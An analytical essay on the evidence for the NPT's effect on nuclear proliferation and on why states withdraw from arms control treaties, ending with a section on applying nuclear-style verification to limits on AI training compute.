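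According to the CSIS essay, the estimated chance that a country was pursuing a bomb in a given year was 6.65 percent for countries outside the treaty and 1.14 percent for members. Membership also made a country less likely to acquire a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that an unmeasured cause would have to be quite strong to reverse their result.

By a rough calculation, if the treaty had no effect and a hidden wish for a bomb explained the whole gap, that wish would have to be at least 5.8 times as common among the non-members as among the members they were matched with (6.65/1.14 ≈ 5.8).

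This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a government that wants a bomb has an obvious reason to avoid the NPT. India joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention but refused the NPT, and a scale built from treaties on every subject could easily miss such a selective refusal. Kaplow (2015) proposes a more specific measure, a "nonproliferation score" that estimates a state's underlying attitude to non-proliferation policy.

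The true effect is therefore probably smaller than a sixfold difference, but members and non-members would have to differ greatly in their unobserved preferences to explain all of it. The finding is the best statistical evidence against the view that treaties only attract states that would have complied anyway. It is much less useful for choosing among the other explanations, since inspectors, fuel contracts and fear of disapproval could each produce the same difference.

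### Why the studies disagree

Fuhrmann and Lupu also tabulated 13 statistical studies of the NPT's effect. Six linked membership to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

One reason is that researchers disagree about when weapons programmes began. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. Its programme began before it joined if researchers date it from the start of work on the Yongbyon reactor, around 1980, but after it joined if they date it from the reprocessing plant, begun later in the decade. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that researchers seldom check whether their findings hold with different dates.

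The dates matter so much because there are few programmes. Suppose a study covers 3,500 years of membership and 1,500 years of non-membership, summed across all countries, and five programmes began in each group. The yearly rate is 0.14 percent for members and 0.33 percent for non-members, so the treaty seems to cut the risk by more than half. If a historian decides that two of the programmes began after their countries joined rather than before, members have seven and non-members three. Both rates are then 0.2 percent, and the treaty no longer seems to reduce the risk.

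The studies also measure different outcomes. Potter describes an analysis by Philipp Bleek in which signing the NPT had no effect on whether states started a weapons programme, but members that had started one were less likely to finish it. A study of whether states start programmes and a study of whether they complete a bomb could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same history. Inspection, export controls and outside pressure fit Bleek's pattern better than norms do, because a government that thought the bomb was wrong would not have started a programme.

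Adjusting for differences between countries can also hide part of the treaty's effect. Kaplow finds that membership increases a state's ability to build a bomb quickly, because it brings civilian nuclear technology. Comparing only countries with equal technology leaves out this effect and makes the treaty look more restraining, while a study without that adjustment measures the restraint and the added capability together. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, whose work Potter also reviews, found that members were only slightly less likely to pursue weapons, and concluded that the spread of technology offset the treaty's restraint. If they are right, the benefits that attract members also weaken the treaty's overall effect.

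The period a study covers also matters. Some studies start in the 1940s, more than twenty years before any state could join the NPT. Their data include members only in later decades, when much else had changed, so differences between members and non-members may partly reflect the period. Fuhrmann and Lupu avoid this problem by starting in 1970.

The effect of the NPT is hard to establish, and so are the effects of other factors. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested the variables that earlier researchers had used and found that only a minority strongly explained which countries sought a bomb, and even fewer improved predictions.

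### Could any study answer the question?

Bressler suspects that the question of the NPT's effect may be "fundamentally unidentified", a term from the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke. He reasons that larger or more accurate datasets would not remove the selection effect, and that matching reduces it only as far as researchers can measure what governments want.

He is right on both points, but the term is too strong. Angrist and Pischke use it for questions that no experiment could answer even in principle, such as whether children do better in first grade if they start school a year later. Children who start later are also a year older when they take the test, and no experiment could separate the two effects. An experiment that assigned NPT membership by lottery could show what membership does to a country. Nobody can run that experiment, but some accident of history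 might come close to it.

Even a lottery would not measure the treaty's whole effect. Bressler also imagines comparing the real world with one in which the NPT never existed, which could give quite a different answer. The treaty may restrain countries that never joined, by assuring them that their neighbours are not building bombs. Exporters also came to demand full inspection from buyers outside the treaty, so non-members lost some of the freedom they had kept by staying out. If non-members hold back for these reasons, comparing them with members understates the treaty's effect. Matching the countries more closely would not fix this, because comparing them cannot measure an effect that reaches all of them.

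Bressler nevertheless considers Fuhrmann and Lupu's result the most credible statistical answer so far, and strong evidence if the hidden differences are limited. He hopes someone will find an outside event that affected membership and nothing else, but recent work has mostly worked around the problem.

### Members that watch one another

The main recent work on the question covers only treaty members. In *Compliance*, a chapter of the book *Signing Away the Bomb*, Kaplow (2022) returns to the argument that a treaty's track record affects later compliance, and tests it on weapons programmes among NPT members. Kaplow found that members were more likely to comply after years with few violations than when cheating was widespread.

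This comparison includes only members, so differences between joiners and holdouts cannot distort it. The result also counts against the view that members never wanted a bomb, since a government with no interest in one should not care much how many others are cheating. It fits better with the version of the national security explanation in which rivals want mutual restraint but fear being the only one to comply.

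Another possible reading is that a dangerous period produced several programmes at once, without any government having lost faith in the NPT. Iraq and Iran, for example, fought each other from 1980 to 1988, and each had grounds to want a bomb whatever the treaty's record was. Potter's project on 13 countries also found little sign that one state's programme prompts others to follow. However, its findings were mostly forecasts of what governments would do, while Kaplow used data on past behaviour.

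Treaties as a whole have a poor record. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and pooled the 82 better ones. The exceptions it found were trade and finance treaties and treaties with enforcement mechanisms. The enforcement exception supports the argument by Downs and colleagues that promises that demand a lot from states need to be backed by penalties. The review is only weak evidence about the NPT, because an average over human rights, the environment and many other fields can hide a treaty that works.

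### The forecasts that failed

Defenders of the NPT often point out that fewer states have built nuclear weapons than American officials once feared. In 1957 American intelligence named ten leading candidates for the bomb, among them Canada, Japan and Sweden. When Kennedy warned of up to 25 nuclear states in 1963, there were four. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, only five of today's nuclear states have acquired the bomb since then: China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Dozens of other countries have the money and skills to build one.

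The gap between 25 and nine measures the treaty's effect only if the forecast was a good estimate of what would have happened without the treaty. Miller (2021) checked nearly 200 American assessments of foreign countries' nuclear intentions made between 1957 and 1966. An assessment counted as correct if it gave better than even odds to an event that happened, or worse than even odds to one that did not. The results below come from the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*.

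| Assessments made in | Correct when they predicted proliferation | Correct when they predicted restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | 44% of 32 | 64% of 11 |
| 1960–66 | 84% of 51 | 88% of 105 |

The early assessments were often wrong even when the analysts were confident. Of the 14 events they treated as certain in 1957 and 1958, 43 percent happened, compared with 94 percent of the 31 they treated as certain in the 1960s. Miller concludes that the analysts had learned from their mistakes. They had wrongly suspected Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany at least twice each in the 1950s, and judged the same countries much more accurately after 1960.

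The NPT cannot explain this improvement. The assessments normally looked ten years ahead, and 92 percent of those made in 1960 were correct, but the treaty entered into force only in 1970. By 1970, the United States already expected most of these countries to go without a bomb. Five of the seven had signed the NPT by then but ratified it only in 1975 or 1976, and they built no bombs in the meantime.

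The analysts expected West Germany to hold back because of the likely Soviet reaction, opposition at home and, in the later assessments, the reaction of its allies. For Japan they cited cost, the American alliance and the danger of nuclear attack on a concentrated population. Judged against later histories, they gave too much weight to West Germany's existing treaty commitments and to public opposition in Japan. All this favours the explanations based on national security and outside pressure. The NPT may still have been useful, because governments that had decided against a bomb in 1965 could have changed their minds in 1985.

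Other policies could also explain the same gap. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* argues that both superpowers wanted to keep their allies non-nuclear, and that this may have done more than the treaty to prevent proliferation. An ISSF roundtable quotes Fuhrmann as saying that Miller's book on sanctions implies the number of nuclear powers would be "far greater than nine" without American policy. A forecast can also turn out wrong partly because governments believe it and act to prevent what it predicts.

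Norms may also help explain why states go without nuclear weapons. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt found that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities began to fall after 1960. They partly credit a 1961 resolution, proposed by Ireland and passed unanimously by the UN General Assembly, that called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They think that countries which became independent afterwards saw going without the bomb as part of being a good member of the world community. But dozens of colonies became independent in those years, and hardly any could have built a bomb, so their arrival would have lowered the share even if no government had changed its mind.

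### What the country histories add

Historians can sometimes see what officials argued about, which no dataset records. In Potter's project, the studies of Japan, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine found that the NPT had a significant though indirect effect, because it strengthened the officials and institutions that opposed building a bomb. The studies of Australia, Iran, Syria, Venezuela and Yugoslavia suggested that the treaty mattered less than people often assume. These findings favour the domestic politics explanation. They could also help to reconcile the statistical results, since a treaty that decides close arguments among officials would have little effect where officials already agreed.

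Potter's own research on the former Soviet republics found that the NPT was only a secondary influence on Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which all gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil and joined the treaty. These cases are therefore weaker evidence for the treaty's defenders than they first appear. Ukraine feared economic collapse and needed foreign capital. Kazakhstan saw the weapons as bargaining chips and wanted help with civilian nuclear energy. The Belarusian leader, Stanislav Shushkevich, was a nuclear physicist who thought the weapons were immoral and unnecessary.

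It is easier to establish how the NPT affects what other states know about a member than how it affects what the member wants. The IAEA could take samples in North Korea in 1992 because the country had joined the treaty and accepted full safeguards. Without its membership, other governments would have had less evidence to act on. A CSIS essay on whether the treaty has limited proliferation argues from cases like this that, without the NPT, the bomb would have been easier to build and harder to stop. This inference is sound for detection, but North Korea still built a bomb, so better information does not always mean fewer weapons.

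### Evidence that could settle it

Government archives would help most. If records showed that ministers wanted a bomb, could have built one, and gave the treaty as their reason for stopping, that would be direct evidence that the treaty restrained them. A few such records from countries without an American security guarantee would be especially valuable, because the guarantee is the main rival explanation for why Japan, South Korea and West Germany did not build nuclear weapons.

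American intelligence files could also improve the statistics. The assessments from 1960 to 1966 were mostly right, so researchers could use them to estimate whether governments wanted a bomb before the NPT existed. This would measure that wish more directly than a state's general habit of joining treaties does. The files Miller used cover only 34 countries, several with a single assessment, so the test would need many more declassified records.

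Another test is to study governments that inherited their membership. Iran's rulers since 1979 did not choose to join the NPT, so their membership is little evidence of what they wanted. Researchers could compare other new leaders with nuclear ambitions, some whose countries were already in the treaty and some whose countries were not. There may be too few cases for statistics, but membership would be closer to randomly assigned than it is when comparing willing joiners with determined holdouts.

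An Iranian withdrawal from the NPT would test Kaplow's theory against the forecasts in Potter's project. Kaplow's theory implies that other members would become more likely to cheat, including some that do not feel threatened by Iran. Potter's project forecast that most countries would carry on as before. If only Iran's rivals responded, the cause would more likely be fear of Iran than lost confidence in the treaty.

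## Why some treaties kept their members and others lost them

North Korea is the only state that has announced it was leaving the NPT. Five countries have left the landmine treaty since December 2025, and the United States has left two of its main treaties with Moscow. The five explanations predict different reasons for leaving. If states join treaties for their security, they should leave when a new threat appears. If powerful states keep members from leaving, members should leave when nobody is able or willing to punish them. If benefits matter most, states should leave when they lose those benefits. If domestic politics matters most, they should leave after a change of government. If norms matter most, few states should leave for any reason.

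Counts of exits alone are misleading because the NPT has about 190 members and the US–Russian treaties have two each. The table therefore uses member-years, each equal to one state's membership for one year, and its totals are rough.

| Treaty | Member-years | Exits | Exits per 1,000 member-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | about 8,800 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Landmine treaty | about 4,000 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Five main US–Russian treaties (ABM, INF, START, Moscow, New START) | about 200 | 2 | 10 |

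In any given year, a party to one of the US–Russian treaties has been almost a hundred times as likely to leave as an NPT member has been. Two exits by the same country are too few for a precise figure, but the gap is very wide.

### The rules on leaving

Article X of the NPT lets a member leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It has to tell the Security Council, but as DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) points out, it does not need the Council's approval.

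The withdrawal clauses of the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START had almost the same wording. The first two treaties required six months' notice and New START required three. The landmine treaty requires six months' notice and an explanation, and a state still at war when the six months end must stay until the war is over. These clauses cannot explain the differences in the table, since the NPT has one of the shortest notice periods and has lost the fewest members.

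In their 2010 article *Exit, No Exit*, Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau treat withdrawal and notice clauses as choices that negotiators make to suit the problem they face. A government that cannot foresee how a treaty will work out wants a way to leave. It also wants its partners to give warning before leaving, so that it has time to respond.

A state that wants a forbidden weapon can cheat in secret or leave the treaty openly. By the formula for deterring cheats, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL to that state. If the gain (G) is 10, the loss (L) is 30 and the chance of getting caught (p) is 20 percent, cheating is worth 8 − 6 = 2. Suppose that leaving is worth only 1, because other states use the notice period to prepare. The state then stays in the treaty and cheats. If better inspection raises p to 30 percent, cheating is worth 7 − 9 = −2, and the state does better to leave. Better inspection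 can therefore lead a state to leave openly instead of cheating in secret, unless other states also penalize leaving.

Some treaties also end on a fixed date. The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. Kaplow explains in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* that the limit was partly meant to reassure the non-nuclear states, which feared that the nuclear powers would have little reason to disarm once the treaty was in place. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, giving up that leverage. An early draft at the 2026 Review Conference, the members' five-yearly meeting, still contained a line recalling that indefinite extension did not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The last draft omitted that line, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome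 amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

START ran for 15 years, and New START had a ten-year term that could be extended by five. Of these four treaties, the United States left only the two with no end date, the ABM and INF treaties. But a fixed term does not make a treaty safer, because it lets either side end the treaty by doing nothing, without having to explain itself or take the blame for leaving.

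### North Korea, 1993 to 2003

North Korea twice announced that it was leaving the NPT, both times soon after other states accused it of cheating. Before the first announcement, in March 1993, IAEA samples had contradicted its account of its plutonium. It had also lost much of its outside support. Moscow recognised South Korea in 1990 and stopped selling the North goods on easy terms, and Beijing recognised the South in 1992. North Korea itself blamed American military exercises with South Korea and bias at the IAEA.

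In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which brought the United States into direct talks. Under the Agreed Framework, signed the following year, North Korea obtained fuel oil and a promise of reactors, which was more than it had gained from quiet membership.

In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. The United States and its partners stopped fuel oil shipments in November, and North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003. A year earlier, President George W. Bush had called North Korea, Iraq and Iran an "axis of evil", and by the time of the withdrawal American forces were gathering to invade Iraq.

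In *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*, Flatoff (2026) calls North Korea's withdrawal illegal because the country did not give proper notice. But no state enforced the notice rule, and the UN did not impose sanctions until 2006. North Korea had already lost the benefits of membership when it left, and China protected it from punishment. The case fits the arithmetic above, since North Korea chose to leave when it could no longer cheat in secret.

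### Two treaties the United States left

The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, although Russia had not violated it. The Soviet Union had dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar, which did violate the treaty, years earlier. But the threat that worried Washington had changed. North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and American officials expected Iran to develop similar missiles. The treaty prevented the United States from building a nationwide defence against either. Bush had also campaigned on missile defence in 2000.

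The US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002. President Vladimir Putin had called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The next day Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that had never entered into force and would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The US decision to withdraw had not prevented another arms treaty between the two countries, who had signed the Moscow Treaty three weeks earlier.

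The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal over the disputed Russian missile. China was a second reason for the withdrawal, because it had never joined the treaty and most of its land-based missiles had ranges that the treaty banned for the United States and Russia. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

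The Obama administration accused Russia of the same violation in 2014 but stayed in the INF Treaty, while the Trump administration left, which suggests that the change of government mattered. The threat had also grown, because by 2017 the United States believed Russia had begun to deploy the missile. During the earlier dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty and eventually got what it wanted from a Soviet leader who was eager for the next agreement. In 2019 the United States had less to offer Russia, and China's missiles gave it a reason to want the kind of missiles the INF Treaty banned.

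### New START

New START survived changes of government in Washington before it expired. *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists, recounts that in late 2020 Donald Trump offered a short extension if Russia would accept new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. Russia refused. Joe Biden agreed to the full five-year extension two weeks after his inauguration.

In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was "suspending" New START, which allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but did not mention suspension. He demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that future talks include Britain and France. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States did the same in response. The State Department still found no large-scale Russian activity above the treaty's limits, although it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the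 warhead limit for parts of 2024.

Suspending New START let Russia end the cooperation that Washington valued while keeping limits that also restrained the American arsenal. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, objected to what he called "compartmentalization", by which he meant that the United States picked out the nuclear issues it cared about and ignored Russia's other concerns. The two countries had mostly kept arms control separate from their other disputes since the 1970s, but by 2023 the war in Ukraine had made this much harder.

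New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year. Trump said that sounded like a good idea but never formally replied. His officials complained that the treaty did not limit Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, in which Russia has a large advantage, or China's growing arsenal. China refused to negotiate, arguing that the two largest nuclear powers should make cuts first.

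Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. This fits the security explanation, in which rivals prefer mutual restraint, but the restraint is fragile without inspections or data. FAS estimates that both countries could nearly double their deployed arsenals by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. Kimball (2026) wrote in October that the major nuclear powers were holding no high-level talks on reducing nuclear danger.

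### Five neighbours of Russia

The defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced on 18 March 2025 that their countries would leave the landmine treaty. Finland decided two weeks later, according to Baltic Sentinel. The Baltic states gave notice on 27 June (China Daily, 2025) and left on 27 December. Finland gave notice on 10 July, and Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty* confirms that it left on 10 January 2026. Poland's notice period ended on 20 February, as MAG had expected.

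All five cited the increased military danger from Russia, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). Finland wants to be able to use mines again and will still support the treaty's humanitarian goals, according to its foreign ministry's *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025). The Baltic states had joined between 2003 and 2005 and Finland in 2012, when a Russian invasion seemed unlikely, and the treaty had not changed since then.

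Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the mine ban treaty. If norms explain why states stay, Norway should be the most reluctant to leave, because it hosted the 1997 conference that agreed the treaty's text. But Norway also has less use for mines than Finland, because its border with Russia is less than 200 km long and Finland's is more than 1,300 km.

The same five countries also belong to the NPT, and none has tried to leave it despite facing the same threat. They are members of NATO, whose nuclear-armed members promise to defend them. Their allies accepted the decision on mines but would strongly oppose a new nuclear programme. Ukraine has also stayed in the NPT while stepping back from the landmine treaty. A country cannot leave the landmine treaty in the middle of a war, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not allow either.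 The United States, Ukraine's most important supplier, had already sent it anti-personnel mines. A serious threat gives a government a reason to leave a treaty, but which treaty it leaves seems to depend on what its protectors will tolerate.

### Iran, which has not left

Iran now has a stronger security argument for leaving the NPT than any member has had since North Korea. Israel and the United States attacked its safeguarded nuclear plants in June 2025, and again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Horovitz and Schneider (2026) report in *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* that critics saw the attacks as an affront to the treaty, because inspectors had found no sign that Iran was diverting nuclear material from those plants.

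Iranian officials say much the same. In August 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said the world had seen that NPT membership did nothing to prevent an American attack (Arab Gulf States Institute, *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*). Ebrahim Rezaei, spokesman for parliament's national security commission, had complained in March that the treaty "has had no benefit for us". A government could make either argument, about security or about benefits, without wanting a bomb.

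FDD (2026), a hawkish American think tank, counts several Iranian threats to leave the NPT since 2004. The former diplomat Hossein Mousavian writes in a recent book that in 2019 he proposed that Iran suspend its NPT commitments while negotiating directly with Trump. AGSI takes the book as a sign that Iran's leaders may have considered leaving seriously, and not only as a bargaining tactic.

The recent bills came after UN sanctions returned in September 2025. Members of parliament agreed on a draft text, but GNA's *Iran takes first steps to exit Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2025) notes that it was not yet on the official agenda and that any exit would need the supreme leader's approval. The next month Mohammad Eslami, who runs Iran's atomic energy organisation, said leaving was "not on the agenda", according to Iran International's *Iran says no plan to leave Nuclear Non-Proliferation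 Treaty*.

Malek Shariati, a member of Iran's parliament, introduced a new bill in March 2026, a month into the war, when parliament was not meeting in person. According to Flatoff, the bill would withdraw Iran from the NPT, repeal the law that implemented the 2015 nuclear deal, and support new agreements with partner countries on peaceful nuclear technology. In September, lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board, as PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported. On 29 September the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said that parliament would consider it, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). The Guardian Council, a body of clerics and lawyers, can veto any bill that parliament passes.

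The bills to withdraw Iran from the Non-Proliferation Treaty had made little progress by late November. On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security commission, said that parliament had registered several of them and would act urgently once the country's leaders agreed. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) adds that Mohsen Rezaei had said Iran might leave if the fighting resumed. Euronews judged that the American midterm elections had made a new full-scale attack less likely for the time being. Iran was still a member at the start of December 2026. Even if it gave notice then and observed the treaty's three-month notice period, it would remain a member until March 2027.

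The analysts who spoke to DW think Iran gains more by threatening to leave the treaty than by leaving it. Behrooz Bayat, a former consultant to the IAEA, says other governments would see an exit as a step towards a bomb, and that it could complicate Russia's work at the Bushehr power plant. Shahin Modarres, an international security analyst, argues that Iran can keep its rivals uncertain by staying in and limiting inspections.

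The three-month notice period is especially dangerous for Iran. The IAEA estimates that turning highly enriched uranium into bomb parts takes one to three weeks, so giving notice would leave Israel and the United States at least four times as long to attack. A government that planned to build a bomb would do better to start work before giving notice, or to give none, as North Korea did.

Under the security explanation, Iran should have left the treaty after either attack. It has stayed, probably because leaving could bring a third attack, which fits the pressure explanation better. But pressure has not made Iran comply. At a Security Council meeting in October 2026, the head of the IAEA was still urging Iran to let inspectors verify its nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

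### A failed conference is not a lost member

The 2026 Review Conference, held in New York from late April to 22 May, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how diplomats from 130 states cut the draft from 13 pages to eight. They dropped paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on a Ukrainian power plant under Russian occupation, apparently because Russia objected. The main remaining obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

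The United States insisted on the sentence. Iran refused it, and complained that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear plants. The conference works by consensus, so either country could have blocked the draft. The conference president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, decided not to put it forward.

Horovitz and Schneider argue that this did little harm to the treaty. In their view, states stay in the NPT because each forgoes the bomb expecting its rivals to do the same, and the review conferences mostly deal with other matters such as disarmament and regional wars. A government can therefore lose every argument at a conference and still want its neighbours to remain non-nuclear. The legal obligations remain in force, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said afterwards.

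The record suggests that failed review conferences do not drive states out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. No state left after the failures of 2005, 2015 and 2022. North Korea left in 2003, three years after a conference that had agreed a detailed programme of disarmament steps. At the 2026 conference, Iran submitted five working papers and kept a largely ceremonial post as vice-president despite American objections, which suggests that it was not about to leave.

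Oliver Meier of the European Leadership Network is more worried. He argues that the nuclear powers now block agreement more readily than anyone else, that nobody has replaced the United States as a broker, and that the treaty is becoming irrelevant. Only six countries sent a minister or someone more senior to the review conference in 2026, less than half as many as in 2022. *The 2026 Review Conference* (Hanson, 2026) lists withdrawals by disillusioned states as one possible future for the treaty.

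Their evidence shows that the meetings are failing, but not yet that members want to leave. Horovitz and Schneider think the real danger would come if Russia and China became more aggressive while the United States lost interest in leading. If they are right, the treaty depends more on how the great powers behave elsewhere than on any document they might sign at its meetings.

### Do violations and exits spread?

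Kaplow's theory of a treaty's track record suggests how one exit could lead to others. He assumes that each state complies as long as enough other states do, and that states differ in how many violations they will tolerate. In 1962, the UN Secretary-General asked governments what it would take for them to renounce nuclear weapons, and most of the 62 that replied said their neighbours would have to do the same.

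A small difference in how many departures one state will tolerate can decide whether a treaty keeps its members. Suppose five neighbours belong to a treaty. The first leaves whatever the others do, the second leaves once one other has left, the third once two have, the fourth once three have and the fifth once four have. When the first leaves, the others follow one by one. If the second state instead waits until two others have left, the first leaves and nobody follows. An observer who knew the five governments fairly well could still fail to predict which would happen.

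Kaplow tested the theory on weapons programmes among NPT members from 1968 to 2010. He measured the track record as the number of members with a programme in a given year minus the number three years earlier. In his three simpler models, each additional violator roughly doubled the odds that a member had a programme (the coefficients run from 0.64 to 0.74, and e^0.7 ≈ 2), so a 1 percent chance would become about 2 percent. The track record had no clear effect when few members accepted full inspection, but a large effect once at least a quarter did. This makes sense because a clean record is not very reassuring if nobody has looked for violations.

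His count of violators includes the country's own programme, so a state that starts one raises the count in the same year. Part of the relationship may therefore result from how he defined the measure. It is safer to conclude that violations cluster in time than that each one causes the next.

Exits from the NPT have not clustered. No other member followed North Korea out, even though its exit reflected very badly on the treaty. In Kaplow's data, no member began a weapons programme between that exit and 2010, while Libya and Syria ended theirs. Other countries may have seen North Korea as a special case, or its neighbours may have trusted the United States to protect them.

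A shared threat explains the group of exits from the landmine treaty better than a loss of confidence in the treaty does. All five countries that left border Russia, and no member far from Russia has followed them. Lithuania had already left the separate treaty on cluster munitions in March 2025, for the same reason. One exit led most clearly to another in the treaties between Washington and Moscow, as Russia's reply to the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty shows. When a treaty has only two parties, either one's exit removes the other's entire reason to comply.

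An Iranian exit could therefore spread among Iran's rivals without endangering the treaty elsewhere. Saudi Arabia's crown prince said in 2018 that his country would match an Iranian bomb as soon as possible. The Iran scholar Sina Azodi warned in May 2026 that a withdrawal could lead other states in the region to reconsider their commitments (ExchangeMonitor, *Iran NPT exit could spur regional proliferation, scholar warns*, 2026). In the example of the five neighbours, the outcome depends on how patient the second state is. Saudi Arabia's patience probably depends on what protection the United States offers.

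### What each explanation predicted

The last table shows whether each explanation would have led an observer to expect the exit, given what had changed beforehand. These judgements rely on hindsight, which tends to make every theory look more accurate than it is. In the final row, on Iran, "yes" means the explanation predicted that Iran would stay.

National security explains the exits best, since nearly every one followed a new threat or a change in the balance between rivals. But it also predicts exits that never happened, including Iran's, and cannot explain why Finland and Poland left one treaty but stayed committed to another under the same threat. Outside pressure and benefits help to explain why other members stayed. Most of the states that left had little to lose, because they were too powerful to punish, their allies did not object, or the benefits had already stopped.

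Norms predicted none of the exits, though they may explain why there have been so few and why governments that leave try so hard to justify it. Domestic politics matters most in the United States, where new presidents made both decisions to leave. It explains little about the exits from the landmine treaty, since the parliaments of the five countries approved them by large majorities.

| Case | National security | Outside pressure | Benefits | Norms | Domestic politics |
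|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea leaves the NPT (2003) | Yes: feared an American attack | Yes: China opposed sanctions | Yes: fuel oil had stopped | No | Partly: closed economy, but no new ruler |
| United States leaves the ABM Treaty (2002) | Yes: new missile threats | Partly: nobody could punish it | Partly: little to lose | No | Yes: new president |
| United States leaves the INF Treaty (2019) | Yes: Russian and Chinese missiles | Partly: nobody could punish it | Partly: little to lose | No | Yes: new president |
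| Russia suspends New START (2023) | Partly: war in Ukraine, but it stayed near the limits | Partly: already under heavy sanctions | No | No | No: same president |
| New START expires (2026) | Partly: China's build-up | Partly: nobody could force a new treaty | No | No | Partly: new president, but the term had run out |
| Five states leave the landmine treaty (2025–26) | Yes: Russia | Yes: allies did not object | Partly: little aid to lose | No | No: broad agreement |
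| Iran stays in the NPT (so far) | No: predicted an exit after the attacks | Yes: leaving could bring another attack | Partly: Russian help at Bushehr | Yes: few members should ever leave | Partly: its leaders have not agreed |

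## Can nuclear-style verification be carried over to AI?

A treaty that limited advanced AI would need something for inspectors to count. Nuclear inspectors count plutonium and uranium, because a bomb needs one of them and few plants can make them. Under most proposals for AI, inspectors would count computer chips instead. To create, or "train", an AI model, developers run an enormous number of calculations on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Researchers call the processing power this takes "compute", and they call the most capable general-purpose models at any given time "frontier AI".

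*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for focusing on compute. Large training runs use buildings and electricity that others can detect, governments can deny chips to a buyer, and a treaty can set a limit as a number of operations. The chip supply chain is also narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

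No treaty limits AI training yet, so nobody has tested these ideas on a government that wants to cheat.

### The case for transfer

Baker (2023) made an early and detailed case that nuclear methods could carry over to AI in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Baker reviewed IAEA safeguards, the checks in the US–Russian treaties, and the sensors that detect nuclear tests. The strongest version of each had no known major failure, although weaker early versions had missed serious violations, as in Iraq. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking AI chips would be no harder than problems nuclear negotiators had already managed.

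Nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear plants were, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where they kept their nuclear missiles. Governments could likewise disclose where their data centres are and let inspectors in, though they might still refuse. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as IAEA safeguards, or less. The strong nuclear systems also grew out of weak ones. IAEA inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all the nuclear plants in a country, and the superpowers tried on-site inspection on medium-range missiles before they applied it to long-range ones. Baker therefore wants governments to set up a limited inspection system for AI early, with powers they can extend quickly in a crisis.

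The clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the states that accept the strictest nuclear inspections mostly have little to hide. Baker's conclusion also depends on a secure and affordable way to check what a chip has been doing without exposing its owner's secrets. Nobody had one in 2023, and much of the research since then has been aimed at developing one.

### What inspectors would check

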